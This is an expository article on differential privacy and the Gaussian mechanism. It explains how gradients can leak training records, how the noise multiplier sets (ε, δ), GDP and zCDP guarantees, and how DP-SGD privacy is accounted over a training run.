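# The Gaussian mechanism and its noise multiplier: what differential privacy does and does not promise against data reconstruction

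## What do differential privacy and data reconstruction mean?

The Gaussian mechanism releases the result of a computation on personal data without exposing any one person's record. It does this by adding random noise from a normal distribution to the result. Its main setting is the noise multiplier, the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the largest effect a single record can have on the result. Developers use the mechanism to train machine-learning models under differential privacy, a mathematical standard for how little the output of a computation may depend on any one record. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that large technology corporations and the US Census Bureau have used differential privacy.

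One purpose of the noise is to prevent data reconstruction. In a reconstruction attack, someone who sees only an output (published statistics, a trained model, or an update that a phone sends during training) works out the content of a record used to produce it, such as a photograph or a hospital file.

### How a gradient can disclose a record

A machine-learning model has parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures how wrong the model's prediction is on a given example. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, that give how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

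In federated learning, many users train one model together. Each computes gradients on their own device and sends only those to a central server, so the raw data never leave the device. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister et al., 2020) mentions hospital data and text prediction on phones among the uses of federated learning. But *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (Phong, Aono et al., 2017) pointed out that the gradients may leak local data to an "honest-but-curious" server, meaning one that follows the protocol but studies what it receives.

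A model with a single neuron illustrates why. Suppose it predicts how many nights a patient will stay in hospital from three inputs: earlier admissions, current medicines, and smoking (1 for yes, 0 for no). It multiplies the inputs by the weights 1, 0.2 and 0.5 and adds a bias of 0.5. Patient A has inputs (2, 5, 1), so the prediction is z = 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4 nights. Patient A actually stayed y = 1 night.

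If the loss is half the squared error, ½(z − y)², its slope with respect to the prediction is the error, z − y = 3. Raising the bias raises the prediction by the same amount, so the bias gradient is also 3. Raising a weight raises the prediction in proportion to the input on that weight, so the weight gradients are 3 × (2, 5, 1) = (6, 15, 3). The server can divide the weight gradients by the bias gradient to get (2, 5, 1), which is exactly A's record. It also has the current weights, so it can recompute the prediction of 4 and subtract the error of 3 to get the length of A's stay, one night.

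Squared error plays no special part here. Under any loss, the weight gradient is the bias gradient times the input, so the division works whenever the bias gradient is not zero. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (2022) gives the same formula for a full layer of such neurons, and Geiping and colleagues proved that the input to a fully connected layer is recoverable wherever the layer sits in a network. (Deep in a network that input is no longer the original image, so attacks on image models usually search for the image numerically.)

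Pooling several people's gradients helps, though less than one might hope. Here is patient A together with a patient B:

| | Inputs | Predicted nights | Actual nights | Bias gradient | Weight gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | (2, 5, 1) | 4 | 1 | 3 | (6, 15, 3) |
| Patient B | (1, 10, 1) | 4 | 3 | 1 | (1, 10, 1) |
| Sum | | | | 4 | (7, 25, 4) |

Dividing the sums gives (1.75, 6.25, 1), which is a weighted average of the two records, three parts A to one part B, and matches neither. The derivation in *ARES* (2026) suggests that a batch of any size would also give a weighted average of its records. The last entry is still exactly 1 because both patients smoke. A server that already knows B's record can also compute B's gradient and subtract it from the sum to get A's gradient.

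### The definition

Differential privacy starts from a comparison between two datasets that differ in one record. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) describes the two standard definitions of these neighbouring datasets: either one has an extra record, or both have the same size and one record has different content. The meaning of a reported guarantee depends on which definition it uses. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a guarantee for adding or removing a record implies one for replacement only with ε doubled, as *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) points out.

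A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the algorithm's own coin flips. The data are fixed, and there is no assumption about what the attacker knows.

The parameter ε allows the probability of any outcome to grow by a factor of at most e^ε when one dataset is swapped for its neighbour. This factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. An old survey technique illustrates the smaller values. Respondents are asked whether they have broken some law, and each flips their true answer with probability one quarter. A guilty respondent is then three times as likely to report "yes" as an innocent one, so ε is the logarithm of 3, about 1.1. No single "yes" proves that the respondent broke the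 law, but with enough respondents the surveyor can still estimate the overall rate.

The parameter δ allows the probability of an outcome to change by a fixed amount, in addition to the proportional change that ε allows. Suppose a release publishes each record in full with probability one in a thousand and otherwise omits it. Changing one person's record shifts the probability of any outcome by at most 0.001, so the release satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. Yet with 100,000 people, it publishes about a hundred records in full. Dwork and colleagues use a similar example to reject what they call a "lottery" philosophy, which sacrifices a few people's privacy on every run. A sensible δ is therefore far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

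Two consequences of the definition matter most in practice. The first is that post-processing, meaning any computation on the output that does not go back to the private data, cannot weaken the guarantee. The original outputs that lead to a given final result form a set S, and the inequality already covers every S. A reconstruction attack is post-processing, however sophisticated it is. The second consequence is composition, which describes how the guarantees combine when there are several releases from the same data. In its simplest form, the ε values add up, and so do the δ values. Because each release uses fresh noise, the probabilities multiply, so the factors e^ε also multiply and their exponents add. Training a model releases a noisy gradient at every step, often for thousands of steps, so the privacy guarantee for training depends on the total over all steps.

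### What an attacker might want to learn

Privacy attacks differ in how much the attacker has to find out. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to learn one bit, which is whether the record was in the dataset. Even that can do harm. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model trained on patients with an infectious disease, where learning that someone's record was in the data reveals that they were infected.

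In attribute inference, an attacker who knows part of a record tries to infer a missing field, such as a diagnosis or an income bracket. If the field has eight equally likely values, the attacker needs three bits of information to identify the right one. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover the whole record. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, at eight bits per pixel, takes 6,272 bits to write down, although an attacker who knows what such images look like needs far fewer.

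*Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) treats all of these as one guessing game in which the attacker must pick the true record from M candidates. With M = 2 the game is membership inference, and as M grows it becomes reconstruction, so the two differ in the number of candidates. The definition of differential privacy is closely related to membership inference because it compares exactly two datasets, and telling them apart is a choice between two candidates.

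### The informed adversary

Theoretical work usually assumes a strong attacker. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) defines an informed adversary who knows the training algorithm and all its settings, the finished model's parameters, and every training record except the target. The adversary may also have background knowledge about the target. The server that subtracted patient B's gradient had the same kind of advantage.

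Balle and colleagues call this attacker unrealistic, but they assume it because a defence that holds against someone who knows everything except the target record also holds against anyone who knows less. Kulynych and colleagues add that the assumption covers attackers who plant records in the training data. This attacker is also already implicit in differential privacy, since the inequality has to hold whatever the other records contain.

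Only randomness in training protects against this attacker, and keeping the method secret does not help. If training were deterministic, an informed adversary with two candidates for the missing record could train the model once with each and see which result matched the released model.

Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024), in *Attaxonomy*, argue that in many settings this adversary is far too strong to guide the choice of privacy parameters, because the assumption ignores protection against the less informed attackers one is likely to meet. This criticism seems right about choosing parameters, but it doesn't undermine the proofs, which hold against stronger attackers than they need to.

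### From membership to reconstruction, and back

An attacker who can rebuild records can also infer membership. In the argument from Balle and colleagues, the informed adversary has two candidates for the missing record, and the developer trained on one of them. The adversary runs the reconstruction attack and guesses whichever candidate is nearer to the result. If the reconstruction error is less than half the distance between the candidates, the guess must be correct. A release that prevents this form of membership inference therefore also prevents accurate reconstruction. This is why Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, can say that a guarantee about membership extends "by proxy" to reconstruction.

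This argument holds only for an informed membership attacker. Salem and colleagues prove that resistance to ordinary membership inference, averaged over random datasets and targets, does not imply resistance to reconstruction by an informed adversary. A low score for a standard membership attack on a particular model is therefore weaker evidence of resistance to reconstruction than it seems.

However, resistance to reconstruction does not imply resistance to an attacker who tries to tell neighbouring datasets apart, as Salem and colleagues prove. For example, suppose a release consists of an eight-bit checksum of one record that is 1,000 random bits long. An attacker with two candidates for the record can compute both checksums and, unless they match, identify the real one, so the release does not protect membership. An attacker with no candidates learns only eight bits and still has 992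 to guess, which makes reconstruction infeasible.

An attacker could try to rebuild records by running a membership test on every possible record and keeping the hits, but with so many possible records, even a low error rate can produce many false hits. A test that wrongly flags 1 percent of non-members will produce about 10,000 false hits on a list of a million candidates. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) shows that this method works when the attacker can design the distribution that the data come from. The attacker draws up a finite list of candidates, and the training set then comes from that list. For 1,000 training records and a failure probability of about 1 percent, the construction uses a list of a hundred million candidates and needs a false-positive rate on the order of one in ten billion. Real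 attackers seldom have a test that accurate or a list known to contain the training records.

Differential privacy therefore limits reconstruction, but the limit this argument gives is weak. When δ is negligible, the tightest bound that Salem and colleagues cite gives an attacker choosing between two equally likely candidates a success rate of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or about 73 percent at ε = 1. Applied to reconstruction through the nearer-candidate argument, this rules out only attacks that accurately rebuild records more than about 73 percent of the time. At ε = 10 the cap is 99.995 percent, which is almost no protection, yet Kulynych and colleagues report that keeping ε below 10 is a common rule of thumb in deep learning.

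These are the odds of guessing whether a record was in the training data, which is often not the secret. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a social network, where anyone can see who has an account but the photographs and messages are private. Balle and colleagues found that values of ε too large to stop an informed membership attack can still stop accurate reconstruction, so the noise may protect those photographs much better than the cap suggests. Anyone who uses the cap to choose a noise multiplier against reconstruction is applying a guarantee about membership to the recovery of whole records.

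## How does the Gaussian mechanism turn noise into a privacy guarantee?

The more a record can change the result, the more noise it takes to hide that record. The Gaussian mechanism therefore starts with a bound on this change, called the sensitivity, and scales the noise in proportion to it.

### Sensitivity and the noise multiplier

Let f(x) be the list of numbers that a computation produces from a dataset x. The sensitivity Δ is the largest distance between f(x) and f(x′) over all pairs of neighbouring datasets x and x′. Distance here means the straight-line (L2) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

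Suppose a hospital publishes the total numbers of earlier admissions, current medicines and smokers among its patients. Replacing patient A, with inputs (2, 5, 1), by patient B, with (1, 10, 1), changes the totals by (−1, 5, 0), which has length √26, or about 5.1. The sensitivity Δ is the length of the largest change that any possible patient could cause. If the hospital counts at most 12 admissions and 12 medicines per patient, the largest change comes from adding a patient with (12, 12, 1), so Δ = √(144 + 144 + 1) = 17.

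Without such limits, one extreme record could move the totals by any amount, and no finite noise would be enough, so private training first clips each gradient to a maximum length C. Adding or removing one gradient then moves the sum by at most C, but replacing one with another that points in the opposite direction can move it by as much as 2C. The sensitivity therefore depends on which definition of neighbouring datasets applies.

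The mechanism releases f(x) + N(0, s²I): it adds to each number a separate draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The noise multiplier is σ = s/Δ. At σ = 1, the hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of 17 to each total, however many patients it has. An error of 17 is negligible in a count of 10,000 smokers but almost as large as a count of 20.

Papers use σ for either quantity. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) uses it for the standard deviation s, while *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the multiplier when describing private training. A reader who confuses the two will misjudge the noise by a factor of Δ.

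### Only one direction matters

A noisy gradient can have millions of coordinates, but the privacy analysis needs only one. Suppose an informed adversary knows that the dataset is either x or x′. The output is then either f(x) or f(x′) plus Gaussian noise. Because the noise is independent and has the same standard deviation in every coordinate, it is distributed the same way in every direction. The adversary can therefore rotate the axes so that the first runs along the line through f(x) and f(x′) without changing the noise distribution. Along every other axis, the two cases have the same centre and the same independent noise, so the adversary can ignore those coordinates and use only the output's position along the line.

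Measured in units of s, that number comes from either N(0, 1) or N(D/s, 1), where D is the distance between the two points. For patients A and B at σ = 1, the gap between the means is 5.1/17 = 0.3. The gap is largest in the worst case, D = Δ, where it equals 1/σ. Balle and Wang prove that the δ needed at a given ε only grows with D, so a guarantee for the worst case covers every other pair. The problem is now to tell N(0, 1) from N(1/σ, 1) using one draw.

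The guarantee does not depend on the number of coordinates, because only the noise along the line between the two candidate outputs affects how well an attacker can tell them apart. The attacker needs both candidates to find that line. Without them, the attacker does not know which direction to look in and faces the noise in all directions at once. In a million coordinates, that noise has a typical length of 1,000 times s, where s is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. The (ε, δ) guarantee does not account for this added difficulty, although it matters a great deal to anyone trying to rebuild a record from scratch.

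### The privacy loss

How much does a particular output tell the attacker? The usual measure is the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how much more likely the output is under the dataset actually used than under its neighbour. Let t be the attacker's number, and suppose that it came from N(0, 1). The normal density at t is proportional to e^(−t²/2), so

privacy loss = ½(t − 1/σ)² − ½t² = 1/(2σ²) − t/σ.

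The loss is linear in t, and t is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, so the loss is also normal, with mean η = 1/(2σ²) and variance 1/σ² = 2η.

At σ = 1 the loss has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. An output with the mean loss is about 1.6 (e^0.5) times as likely under the true dataset as under the other one. In 31 percent of releases the loss is negative, so the output is more likely under the wrong dataset. At σ = 4 the mean falls to 0.03 and the share of misleading outputs rises to 45 percent, close to the 50 percent of a coin toss.

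The loss grows without limit as t becomes more negative. The Gaussian mechanism therefore cannot satisfy the definition with δ = 0 for any ε, as *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) notes. δ must be positive to allow for the rare outputs with a large loss.

### From the loss to ε and δ

The classical formula for the noise multiplier is

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, for ε and δ between 0 and 1.

At δ = 10⁻⁵ the square root is 4.84, so achieving ε = 1, at the edge of the permitted range, requires a σ of about 4.84.

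The proof behind this formula requires a σ large enough that the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ. This is sufficient for differential privacy because the factor e^ε covers the outputs with a smaller loss and δ covers the rest. But it is stricter than necessary. Outputs with a loss above ε can also occur under the neighbouring dataset, so δ only has to cover the amount by which their probability exceeds e^ε times their probability under that dataset. The proof uses δ to cover their whole probability. It also replaces the exact tail of the normal distribution with a simpler upper bound.

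The excess noise is greatest when ε is small. As ε approaches zero, the noise required by the formula grows without bound, yet Balle and Wang show that σ = 1/(2δ) achieves ε = 0. The classical argument cannot prove this for δ below one half, because the privacy loss is above zero more than half the time at any σ.

Balle and Wang's exact condition restores the missing credit. The Gaussian mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if

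Φ(1/(2σ) − εσ) − e^ε · Φ(−1/(2σ) − εσ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from N(0, 1) falls below z.

Both terms concern the same set of outputs, those with a loss of at least ε. By the formula for the loss, these are the outputs with t ≤ 1/(2σ) − εσ. Under the dataset actually used, t is centred on 0, so the probability of landing in the set is Φ(1/(2σ) − εσ). Under the neighbour, t is centred on 1/σ, which lowers the probability to Φ(−1/(2σ) − εσ). Differential privacy lets the true dataset's probability exceed e^ε times the neighbour's by at most δ, which is the inequality above. No other set of outputs gives a larger excess, because any output outside this set satisfies the e^ε limit on its own and including it would only reduce the excess.

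At ε = 1 and σ = 3.73, the mechanism's output falls in the set about 16.2 times in 100,000 on the true dataset and about 5.6 times on the neighbour. Multiplying 5.6 by e gives 15.2, and the difference of 1.0 in 100,000 is δ = 10⁻⁵. The classical proof counts all 16.2 toward δ, so keeping δ at 10⁻⁵ would require raising σ to about 4.4. The proof's rough tail bound raises it further, to 4.84.

| ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | σ from the classical formula | σ from the exact condition |
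|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.69 | 7.03 |
| 1 | 4.84 | 3.73 |
| 4 | 1.21 (outside its range) | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.48 (outside its range) | 0.50 |

At ε = 1, the exact condition requires about 40 percent less noise variance than the classical formula for the same privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, the classical formula gives too little noise. Its σ of 0.48 yields a true δ of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the intended value. Balle and Wang prove that for large ε the multiplier must be at least 1/√(2ε), which shrinks more slowly than the formula's 1/ε, so the formula was bound to fail at some point. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) describes a "long-time misuse" of the classical mechanism in the literature. A computer can solve the exact condition by bisection, so there is little reason to keep using the formula.

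### One mechanism, a whole curve of guarantees

The exact condition also gives the smallest possible δ for each ε when σ is fixed. With σ = 1, that δ is 0.127 at ε = 1, 0.021 at ε = 2, and 0.0015 at ε = 3. It falls to 10⁻⁵ at ε of about 4.4 and to 3 × 10⁻⁹ at ε = 6. All of these pairs describe the same mechanism with the same noise, so a single quoted pair is only one point on a curve.

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, describe the whole curve through the attacker's error rates. An attacker testing whether a record was in the data can make two mistakes, a false positive (declaring it present when it was absent) and a false negative (the reverse). The trade-off function f gives the lowest false-negative rate that any test can reach at each false-positive rate α, so a higher f means better privacy.

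For Gaussian noise, the function follows from the one-number problem. The best test declares the record present when the attacker's number exceeds some threshold. To keep the false-positive rate at α, the threshold has to sit at Φ⁻¹(1 − α), the point that N(0, 1) exceeds with probability α. The test misses the record whenever a draw from N(1/σ, 1) falls below that threshold, so

f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ), with μ = 1/σ.

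A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy (μ-GDP) if telling any two neighbouring datasets apart from its output is at least as hard as telling N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1). This description is exact for the Gaussian mechanism. Dong and colleagues prove that μ-GDP is equivalent to the entire collection of (ε, δ) pairs that the exact condition generates, so reporting μ alone loses no information.

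Zero-concentrated differential privacy, or ρ-zCDP, is a related way to describe the guarantee with one number. It limits the Rényi divergences, a family of distances indexed by an order λ above 1, between the output distributions of neighbouring datasets. Higher orders give more weight to outputs with a large privacy loss. The divergence of each order must be at most ρλ, and one Gaussian release meets this condition with ρ = 1/(2σ²), which equals η, the mean privacy loss. The main advantage of zCDP is that the ρ values of repeated releases add up.

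| σ | μ | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 1.9% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 2.0 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 9.2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 37% |

Dong and colleagues judge values of μ by how well they protect against membership inference, not reconstruction. They call μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. They regard μ = 3, which corresponds to σ = 1/3, as basically non-private, because an attacker can then keep both error rates down to about 7 percent.

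The last column of the table shows how much information a single (ε, δ) pair leaves out. At σ = 1, an attacker who accepts 1 percent false positives detects the record at most 9.2 percent of the time. If we know only that the mechanism is (4.4, 10⁻⁵)-differentially private, the best cap we can put on the detection rate is e^ε × 0.01 + δ, or about 80 percent. This cap is about 70 points higher, even though the noise is the same, because the pair describes the mechanism less precisely than σ does.

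The 2020 US Census redistricting data, for example, have a published ε of 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, which by itself puts almost no limit on an attacker. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, analyzed the zCDP guarantee from which the Census Bureau had derived that ε. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, this guarantee limits an attacker's detection rate to about 70 percent at most, the same limit that ε = 4.25 with δ = 0 would give. This is weak but meaningful protection against a worst-case attacker.

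Single (ε, δ) pairs also make poor comparisons, because ranking mechanisms by ε alone can put them in the wrong order. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, point out that a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ (μ = 1.26) is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ (μ = 1.31).

The lost information can also reduce accuracy. Kulynych and colleagues compared the usual practice of choosing an (ε, δ) pair and then translating it into attack risk with setting the noise directly from a limit on the attacker's error rates. The direct method needed as little as half the noise for the same stated risk. When they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to classify text, using less noise could raise accuracy by 18 percentage points.

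### What δ means for Gaussian noise

The definition allows privacy to fail completely with probability δ, as the "lottery" release showed, and people often read δ as the probability of such a failure. Canonne (2021), in *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?*, argues that the algorithms people actually use do not behave this way, because privacy losses become steadily rarer as they get larger instead of jumping straight to complete failure.

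For the Gaussian mechanism at σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is about 4.4, and the privacy loss exceeds that value about 5 times in 100,000 releases. (This probability is larger than δ because δ includes only the excess that the factor e^ε does not cover.) A loss above ε does not expose the record, and it is usually only a little above 4.4. The loss exceeds 6 about twice in 100 million releases, and even a loss of 6 shifts the odds between two particular candidates by a factor of only about 400. The probability of a loss above twice ε is below 10⁻¹⁶.

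An observer can never be certain which of the two datasets produced an output, because every output possible under one is also possible under the other. Terada and colleagues define catastrophic failure as the existence of a test that sometimes detects the record and never raises a false alarm. Both μ-GDP and ρ-zCDP rule out such a test, but a single (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero does not.

The reassurance therefore depends on knowing which mechanism was used. Gomez and colleagues prove that for any ε and any positive δ, some mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy but does not satisfy μ-GDP for any finite μ. A company that publishes only "ε = 4.4, δ = 10⁻⁵" has not ruled out a one-in-100,000 chance of full disclosure. Adding that the release used Gaussian noise with σ = 1 would rule this out.

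### Would another kind of noise do better?

The exact condition gives the smallest Gaussian noise that meets a privacy target, but noise from a different distribution might meet the same target with less error. Two papers from 2026 reach different answers for long lists of numbers and for single numbers.

Wei, Bienstock and Polychroniadou (2026) prove in *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism and Improved Low-Dimensional Mechanisms* that, in the limit of long lists, no other additive noise can reach a lower δ than Gaussian noise. The proof fixes ε and the mean squared error as the number of coordinates grows, and it requires the target δ to be small enough. This requirement is mild, since it allows every δ up to at least 0.65 at ε = 1 and at least 0.29 at ε = 8.

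Their proof begins by rotating the noise at random, which leaves the error unchanged and cannot increase the worst-case δ, so it is enough to consider noise with no preferred direction. With many coordinates, this noise looks almost normal along any single line, with a variance that depends on its overall length. If the length varies between draws, the noise acts like a Gaussian with a random variance. When δ is small, this variation can only weaken privacy, because the draws with too little noise add more to δ than the draws with extra noise take away.

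The theorem gives no rate, so a developer cannot use it to work out how many coordinates are enough. For short lists, Wei and colleagues found noise distributions with up to 15 percent less mean squared error than either Gaussian noise or its closest competitor, the multi-dimensional version of Laplace noise. These gains appeared only in selected settings and shrank quickly as coordinates were added. Wei and colleagues still treat Gaussian noise as the default in high dimension, the relevant case for a gradient with millions of entries.

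For a single number, the possible improvement is much larger. *Mind the Gap* (Liu, Selvi and Wiesemann, 2026) builds noise from several normal distributions centred on multiples of the sensitivity, with weights that fall by a factor of e^ε at each step away from zero. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this mixture has a mean absolute error 68 percent lower than the best single Gaussian, and it did better in 142 of the 150 settings tested. For ε well below 1, established alternatives such as Laplace noise with its tails cut off can do even better.

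Cutting off the tails makes some outputs impossible under one of the two datasets, so an attacker who sees one of these outputs knows for certain which dataset was used. The error figures don't reflect this drawback. With such noise, part of δ is a chance of certain detection. The mixtures avoid this because they keep their Gaussian tails. Liu and colleagues show that they satisfy ρ-zCDP by the same formula as a single Gaussian with the same standard deviation as each component.

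Both papers compare noise distributions by the (ε, δ) guarantee each achieves for a given error, so neither shows which distribution best protects a whole record from reconstruction by an attacker who has no candidates for it.

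## How does the noise multiplier set the guarantee of a whole training run?

The noise multiplier σ limits what one step of training can disclose. The guarantee for a whole run also depends on the number of steps and how often each record is used.

### One step of DP-SGD

Most private training uses differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. One step works like this:

1. Draw a batch. Each record enters it with probability q, the sampling rate, independently of all other records. This is called Poisson sampling.
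2. Compute a separate gradient g for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to the clipping norm C: if g is longer than C, multiply it by C/‖g‖, and otherwise leave it alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add noise from N(0, σ²C²I) to the sum.
5. Divide by the expected batch size, which is q times the number of records.
6. Use the result to move the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

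Patient A's gradient, with the bias as its last entry, was (6, 15, 3, 3), which has length 16.7. Clipping with C = 5 shrinks it to about (1.8, 4.5, 0.9, 0.9). Clipping alone protects none of A's inputs, because dividing the first three entries by the last still gives (2, 5, 1). But at σ = 1, step 4 adds a random draw with standard deviation 5 to every entry, which hides the bias gradient of 0.9.

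The privacy analysis assumes that the attacker sees all the noisy gradients. The finished model inherits the guarantee because it is post-processing of those gradients, as Hayes and colleagues explain. Publishing only the finished model does not in general improve the guarantee, at least without further assumptions about the loss function, according to a result cited by Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) in *Scalable DP-SGD*.

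### What the clipping norm and the batch size change

Doubling C doubles both the most that one record can add to the sum and the noise. Their ratio stays the same, so changing C alone doesn't change the guarantee. It does affect learning, because clipping distorts most of the gradients if C is too small, and the noise overwhelms them if C is too large. A record whose gradient is well below C gets more protection than is guaranteed, because the noise is scaled to a gradient of length C.

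A larger batch reduces the noise in the average gradient. The noise is added to the sum of gradients once, regardless of batch size, so after division by a batch size B its standard deviation is σC/B per coordinate. At σ = 1 that is 0.01C for a batch of 100 and 0.0001C for a batch of 10,000, while the average gradient stays about the same size. In the experiments of *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026), the privacy noise was 26 to 192 times as large as a bound on the ordinary sampling error in language modelling, and 37 to 103 times as large in image classification. For training with this much noise, Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma: The world's most capable differentially private LLM*, recommend a much smaller model and a much larger batch than one would use without privacy.

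A larger batch weakens privacy, because drawing more records from the same dataset raises q. To hold the guarantee fixed over a given number of epochs (passes through the data), a developer may have to raise σ as well. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* distinguishes two cases. With σ above about 1 and many epochs, σ has to grow like √B, so the noise in the average falls only like 1/√B. With σ below about 1 and few epochs, σ barely has to increase, so the noise falls almost like 1/B.

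### Adding up the steps

Suppose first that every record takes part in every step, so q = 1. In the worst case, each step gives the attacker one number, drawn from N(0, 1) if the record is absent and from N(1/σ, 1) if it is present. After T steps the attacker has T such numbers with independent noise, and the best test adds them up. The sum has mean 0 or T/σ and standard deviation √T. Dividing by √T leaves one number from either N(0, 1) or N(√T/σ, 1), so the whole run is exactly as private as a single Gaussian release with

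μ = √T/σ.

Over T steps, the ρ values of zCDP add up to ρ = T/(2σ²), which matches μ = √T/σ because ρ = μ²/2. The worst case is the same at every step because clipping always limits each record's contribution to C, even though later gradients depend on earlier outputs through the parameters.

At σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a single step has ε = 4.38. After 100 steps, μ = 10 and ε rises to 91.8, at which the exact condition gives δ = 1.46 × 10⁻⁵ − 0.45 × 10⁻⁵, or about 10⁻⁵. Adding the ε and δ values of the 100 steps would have given ε = 438 at δ = 0.001, a much weaker guarantee than the exact one. But even an ε of 92 does not protect against membership inference, and bringing it back to 4.4 over 100 steps would take σ = 10.

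### What sampling adds

In most runs each record takes part in only a small share of the steps, and the attacker does not know which ones. To see how much this helps, measure the output along the direction of the target's gradient, in units of C. Without the target, the attacker's number comes from N(0, σ²). With it, the number comes from the mixture

(1 − q)·N(0, σ²) + q·N(1, σ²),

because the target sits out the step with probability 1 − q and shifts the output by 1 with probability q. An output x is then 1 − q + q·e^((2x − 1)/(2σ²)) times as likely with the target in the dataset as without it. At σ = 1, an output of x = 3 is about 12 times as likely if the target takes part in every step. At q = 0.01 it is only 1.11 times as likely, since the attacker cannot rule out that the noise alone produced it.

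An accountant is a program that adds up the privacy loss over the steps of a run. A Rényi accountant averages powers of the likelihood ratio above. For the square, the average over outputs produced without the target is

1 + q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1).

This term is proportional to the square of the sampling rate q, so cutting q to a tenth cuts the term to a hundredth, while keeping the same number of epochs takes only ten times as many steps. The term also contains the factor e^(1/σ²) − 1, which is 0.28 at σ = 2, 1.7 at σ = 1 and 54 at σ = 0.5, so the privacy loss grows quickly once σ falls below 1. The accountant repeats the calculation for many powers, adds the logarithms over the T steps, converts each total to an ε and keeps the lowest.

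That conversion loses some precision. Numerical accountants avoid this by tracking the whole distribution of the privacy loss. The total loss is a sum of independent losses, one per step, so they can compute its distribution by repeated convolution, usually with a fast Fourier transform, and then find δ for any ε. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (Feldman and Shenfeld, 2026) calls this the standard approach for DP-SGD. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) includes an example with σ = 0.5, 10,000 steps, q = 1/10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, where the Rényi accountant gives an ε of 3.43 and the numerical one gives 1.96.

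Both figures describe the same run, and the better accountant gives a smaller ε without making the training any more private. *That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme case. For a classifier trained with a noise multiplier of 1.06, adding up the steps gives ε = 8,421, an older composition theorem gives 37,722, and a Rényi accountant gives 10, all at δ = 10⁻⁵. The classifier is the same in all three analyses, and a membership attack on it detected 7.8 percent of the training records at a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

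The comparison misleads in the other direction when ε is held fixed. To reach ε = 10 by simple addition, Erlingsson and colleagues had to add so much noise that the classifier kept 3 percent of its non-private accuracy. With the Rényi accountant it kept 71 percent, and the attack did somewhat better because there was less noise. The additional leakage comes from the smaller σ, not from the accounting method itself.

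### Two published runs

When a run has many steps and no single step matters much, the total loss is close to normal, and the run behaves roughly like one Gaussian release with

μ ≈ q·√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

Gomez and colleagues report a 2022 image-classification run with σ = 9.4, T = 2,000 and q = 0.33. For this run, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is 0.0114. Multiplying by T gives 22.8, the square root is 4.77, and multiplying that by q gives μ ≈ 1.57. The exact condition then gives ε of about 7.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. With this μ, an attacker who accepts 10 percent false positives can detect a record at most about 61 percent of the time, which matches the figure Gomez and colleagues obtained from a numerical accountant. A cruder estimate quoted by Hayes and colleagues, ε ≈ q√(T log(1/δ))/σ, gives 5.3, which makes the run look safer than it is.

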